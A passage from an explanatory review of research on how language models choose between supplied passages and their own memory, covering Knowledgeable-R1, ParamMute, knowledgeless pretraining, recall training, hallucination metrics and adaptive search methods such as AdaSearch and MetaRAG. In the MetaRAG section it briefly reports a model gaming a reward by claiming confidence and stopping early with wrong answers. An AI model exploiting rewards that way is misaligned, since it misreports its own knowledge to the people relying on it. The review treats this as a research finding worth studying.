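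If the passage is right and memory is wrong, the same calculation gives answers from the passage an advantage of +1 and remembered answers an advantage of −1. But most passages are useful, so these penalties would soon teach the model never to answer from memory. The method therefore multiplies negative advantages for remembered answers by a factor β between 0.01 and 1, which it adjusts during training.

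On one question set, β fell to 0.01 within eight steps. The paper attributes this to the model quickly detecting that the passages were unreliable. But under the paper's formula, β falls when answers from the passage earn more reward than remembered ones, which suggests that the passages were reliable. Fixing β at 0.01 from the start worked almost as well on that set, with an average score of 56.0% instead of 56.4%.

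### What the policy learned

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns are averages over three question sets from ConFiQA, a collection with both true and altered passages. The third column uses questions from the Chinese pharmacists' licensing exam, paired with unrelated documents.

| Training and prompt | Correct passage | False passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
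| No training, question only | 28.0% | 28.0% | 64.5% |
| No training, with passage | 68.8% | 10.9% | 62.2% |
| Ordinary GRPO, with passage | 78.3% | 24.2% | 66.5% |
| Knowledgeable-R1, with passage | 77.2% | 36.9% | 67.6% |

Knowledgeable-R1 scored almost 13 points higher than ordinary GRPO when the passage was false, about one point higher when it was irrelevant, and about one point lower when it was correct. On questions that the untrained model could answer without a passage, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 78% with false passages and GRPO scored 56%.

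Most of the improvement comes from reusing remembered answers in step 3. On one set of questions, where memory was right and the passage was wrong, removing the recall term lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 75.8%. Removing the third term as well lowered it to 46.5%.

The model's accuracy with correct passages was high, so it had not simply learned to ignore what it was shown. In that respect, it did better than the fine-tuned models in the 27-model study, which resisted right and wrong claims alike. But operators still face a trade-off. On ConFiQA's multi-conflict questions, doubling the weight of the passage term raised accuracy with correct passages from 75.5% to 78.0% and lowered accuracy with false ones from 37.3% to 32.7%.

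A larger concern is that half of the ConFiQA training passages were false. With that mix, Knowledgeable-R1 led ordinary GRPO by 17 points on multi-step questions with false passages. The lead shrank to 9 points when a quarter of the training passages were false and to 3 points when 1% were. The paper presents the remaining 3 points as proof that the model learned to tell good passages from bad ones. It may have learned this to some extent, but most of its lead depended on training with far more false passages than an ordinary search is likely to return.

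The false test passages came from the same collection as the false training passages, so the model may have learned to spot signs of the kind of editing used in that collection. A test with false passages from another source would help show whether it did.

### Weakening memory so that evidence wins

If the supplied text is nearly always right, a simpler policy is to make the model worse at remembering. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama-3-8B in *ParamMute*. Feed-forward blocks store much of a model's factual knowledge. The researchers found that some of these blocks, in the middle and later layers, were more active when the model's answer contradicted the supplied text, so they switched off the eight whose activity differed most.

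They then fine-tuned the model to give the passage's answer, with an extra penalty:

penalty = max(0, γ − log P(answer with passage) + log P(answer without passage))

The penalty falls to zero once the passage raises the log probability of the answer by at least γ. A model can achieve this by using the passage better or by becoming worse at answering without it.

The main test used questions that the model consistently answered wrongly from memory, each paired with a correct passage. The share of answers taken from the passage rose from 63.4% to 69.5%, and the share of wrong answers from memory fell from 10.9% to 6.2%. Fine-tuning alone gave 69.5% and 7.0%, so switching off the blocks added very little.

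The gain on ConFiQA's false passages was much larger, from 15% to 70%. Huang and colleagues count this as a success because they grade faithfulness to the passage. Knowledgeable-R1 was designed to prevent these answers, so training a model for both scores at once would reward and penalize the same reply.

They don't report the model's accuracy without a passage, but they do report its perplexity on the right answer, which is higher when the model assigns that answer a lower probability. They describe the perplexity without a passage as "extremely high", which is what the penalty encourages.

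### Models that never learned the names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) intervened before the model had any memories to suppress, by replacing the names of people, places, organizations and other entities in the pretraining text with placeholders. "Barack Obama was born in..." might become "Person74 was born in...", with the same placeholder wherever that name appeared in the document. They left dates and numbers unchanged. At test time, a program replaced the names in the question and the evidence, then restored them in the answer.

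The table shows the effect on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The first column of scores averages four tests that supply evidence, and the second averages two that don't.

| Names replaced in pretraining | With evidence | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1 | 34.1 |
| Half | 44.5 | 20.9 |
| Three quarters | 47.3 | 9.0 |
| All that the program detected | 48.1 | 2.9 |
| None at first, then all in continued training | 46.8 | 28.5 |

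(The main results for the same model average 50.6 and 55.6 with evidence, instead of 43.1 and 48.1, but the gain is the same size.)

Full replacement raised the score by 5 points when the model had evidence and lowered it by 31 when it didn't. In a larger training run, the model's score on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, also rose from 35.7 to 44.9 when it had to answer from Wikipedia search results. The share of questions it declined to answer rose from 11% to 19%.

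The models had at most 3 billion parameters and trained on at most 20 billion tokens, a tiny amount by current standards. Placeholders may also make reading easier, since "Person74" in the question exactly matches "Person74" in the passage. When the researchers left the real names in at test time, one fact-checking score dropped from 93.8 to 89.6.

These methods mostly remove the choice instead of teaching the model to make it. A model with no stored facts about Paris has no basis for rejecting a passage that puts it in England. In Bayesian terms, its prior is nearly flat, so any source it treats as better than chance determines its answer. Cohen and colleagues added irrelevant and misleading sentences to the evidence, and their model lost less accuracy than the ordinary one (9 points instead of 13). But that mainly tests whether a model can find the right sentence, and when all the evidence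 is false, the model needs some stored facts of its own.

The last row of the table is more promising. Continued training on anonymized text gave about three quarters of the gain with less than a fifth of the loss, so a model may not have to forget facts to read better. However, this model also had extra training, and the comparison doesn't include a model with the same amount of extra training on ordinary text.

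### Rewarding better recall

The opposite approach is to make the model's memory more useful. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that adding "think step-by-step" to a prompt slightly improved recall in four reasoning models. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 61.2%. The instruction did not improve its performance in mathematics, presumably because it had already learned to reason well about mathematical problems.

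They then trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, without showing it any documents. An exact answer earned 1 point, a longer reply containing the answer earned 0.5, and anything else earned 0. A reply in the wrong format lost 0.1. Accuracy rose to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. This training can't help the model recall facts it never stored, and on SimpleQA, a much harder set of questions about obscure facts, accuracy went from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance.

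It is unclear what the model learned to do. Its reasoning traces grew from an average of 94 tokens to only 107, and often the right answer just appeared in them sooner.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compares existing models with reasoning on and off, without training any, and offers two explanations for why reasoning helps recall. One is that extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. When the model gave a single answer, its accuracy on a checked version of SimpleQA was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with real reasoning, so the filler alone produced most of the gain.

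The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Without reasoning, Gemini gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order. The researchers removed the entry that contained the answer and put the remaining facts in the prompt, and Gemini then answered correctly with reasoning off. When they allowed 100 attempts per question, such facts helped much more than filler of the same length.

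Recalled facts can also be wrong. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with an error. Hard questions cause both wrong facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question. Choosing only traces whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding such traces in training. However, they checked the facts with web search, and a system that can search for every fact in a trace could also search for the answer.

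Better recall could make conflicts harder to resolve, because it may help a model recall outdated facts as much as current ones. Neither study tested what happens when a document contradicts the recalled answer.

### When a guess costs nothing

Ma and Hewitt's reward gives 0 for a wrong answer and 0 for "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Penalizing wrong answers would change this. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −c and declining scores 0, guessing has a positive expected reward only when the model's chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). When c is 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure.

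The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is:

wrong answers / all questions that the model did not answer correctly

The denominator includes questions that the model declined to answer, so the rate measures how often the model gives an answer instead of declining when its memory fails.

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, not among all its answers. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 8. Its rate is 12/20, or 60%. Another gets 40 right and 3 wrong, and declines 57, for a rate of 5%. The first model guesses far more often on questions it can't answer correctly, but it also gives twice as many right answers. A model could score 0% by declining every question, so the rate is informative only alongside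 the number of right answers.

A model that doesn't recognize the limits of its memory may also fail to look things up when it has a search tool.

### Searching when the model is unsure

One way to decide when to search is to measure the model's uncertainty. Das and Roy (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, describe a system called MARTA that does this before the model writes its first word. They present it in the language of thermodynamics, but the main signals are simple. One is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token:

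entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

The other measure is the margin, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.57 bits and the margin is 0.85. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is about 1.56 bits and the margin is 0.05. A simple rule would trigger a search in the second case but not in the first.

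MARTA gives both numbers, along with the model's internal state, to a small trained gate. The gate also reads short descriptions of the available documents, and searches only if one of them scores higher than the option of not searching. The gate takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 450 for a search.

The gate made the right decision on 99.2% of coding problems and 68.4% of questions that required several facts. Without the document descriptions, it made the right decision on 61.2% of the questions that required several facts. That difference is about 7 points, although the text gives it as more than 17. The gate also rejected 87.6% of documents that resembled the question without answering it.

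These results don't show that uncertainty is a good trigger. The cases where the gate was supposed to rely on memory were everyday small talk, which a program can tell apart from coding problems without measuring uncertainty. Das and Roy also scored the decisions to search, not the final answers.

Any rule based on uncertainty also has the same weakness as the self-ratings in Cao and colleagues' harness, because a model can have high confidence in an outdated fact. If it still has high confidence that Argentina holds the World Cup after another team has won it, the system won't search.

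### Training a model to search only when needed

A model rewarded only for right answers tends to search all the time. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way. The model searched for every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory.

The researchers' own method trains the two abilities separately. First, the model practises answering both with and without search. Then the researchers have it answer each training question several times from memory. If at least half of the answers are right, they label the question as needing no search. The model learns to reason briefly and predict the label. In use, it makes this prediction first and searches only if it predicts that the question needs a search.

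The table shows averages over seven question sets for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Reward | Right answers | Right when it relied on memory | Questions memory could answer where it did not search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 38.1% | almost never relied on it | 0.0% |
| Right answer, minus 0.05 per search | 33.2% | 36.1% | 76.8% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 45.1% | 68.8% |

Penalizing each search made the model skip searches it needed. AdaSearch lost less accuracy and cut unnecessary searches by 34 to 38%. But even after this training, when the model decided its memory was good enough, it was wrong more than half the time.

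Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, instead reward a model for acting on its own judgement. At each step of training, they ask the model whether it can answer confidently and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" is more likely, the model should answer, and if "No" is, it should search. The reward is:

reward = C × (1 + 0.1 × share of steps that matched the model's judgement)

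C is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This directly targets the gap between monitoring and control. Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.4% accuracy, versus 43.9% for the best competing method, but it searched more often (1.74 times per question instead of 1.25).

In tests with the 3-billion-parameter version, the bonus for matching actions to judgements reduced searches but did not improve accuracy. Adding it cut searches per question from 2.14 to 1.60, while accuracy went from 41.9% to 41.7%. When Qi and colleagues also gave the bonus for wrong answers, accuracy fell to 39.6% and searches to 1.12. The model could then earn part of its reward by judging that it could answer and stopping early, even if the answer was wrong.

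### Where the labels come from

Rewarding a model for choosing the better source requires knowing which source was better. Knowledgeable-R1 and both search methods compare each answer with a stored correct one. ParamMute takes the passage's answer as correct. Cohen and colleagues need no such labels in pretraining, but only because they decide in advance that the model should follow the evidence.

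Real questions rarely come with a correct answer to train on. Someone who asks a chatbot who won the World Cup usually doesn't know, so their reaction can't show whether the document or the model's memory was right. Developers can train the model on questions with known answers and hope it also chooses well on real ones, but the clues that reveal an edited passage in a dataset may be missing when a web page contains an ordinary mistake.

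Stored answers also go out of date. AdaSearch and MetaRAG both used Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024, to search a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. On some questions, the model's memory was probably newer than the documents, whereas a chatbot searching today's news finds documents newer than its memory. If the stored answer was as old as the documents, a model that correctly remembered a later change would have received no reward for it.

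Dated records of changes, such as those that Wallat and colleagues took from Wikidata, could provide better labels. A developer could mix true updates with planted errors about the same kinds of facts and reward the model for telling them apart. The developer would need to keep collecting new changes, because once a change enters the next model's training data, that model's memory agrees with the evidence and the question no longer tests how it chooses between them.
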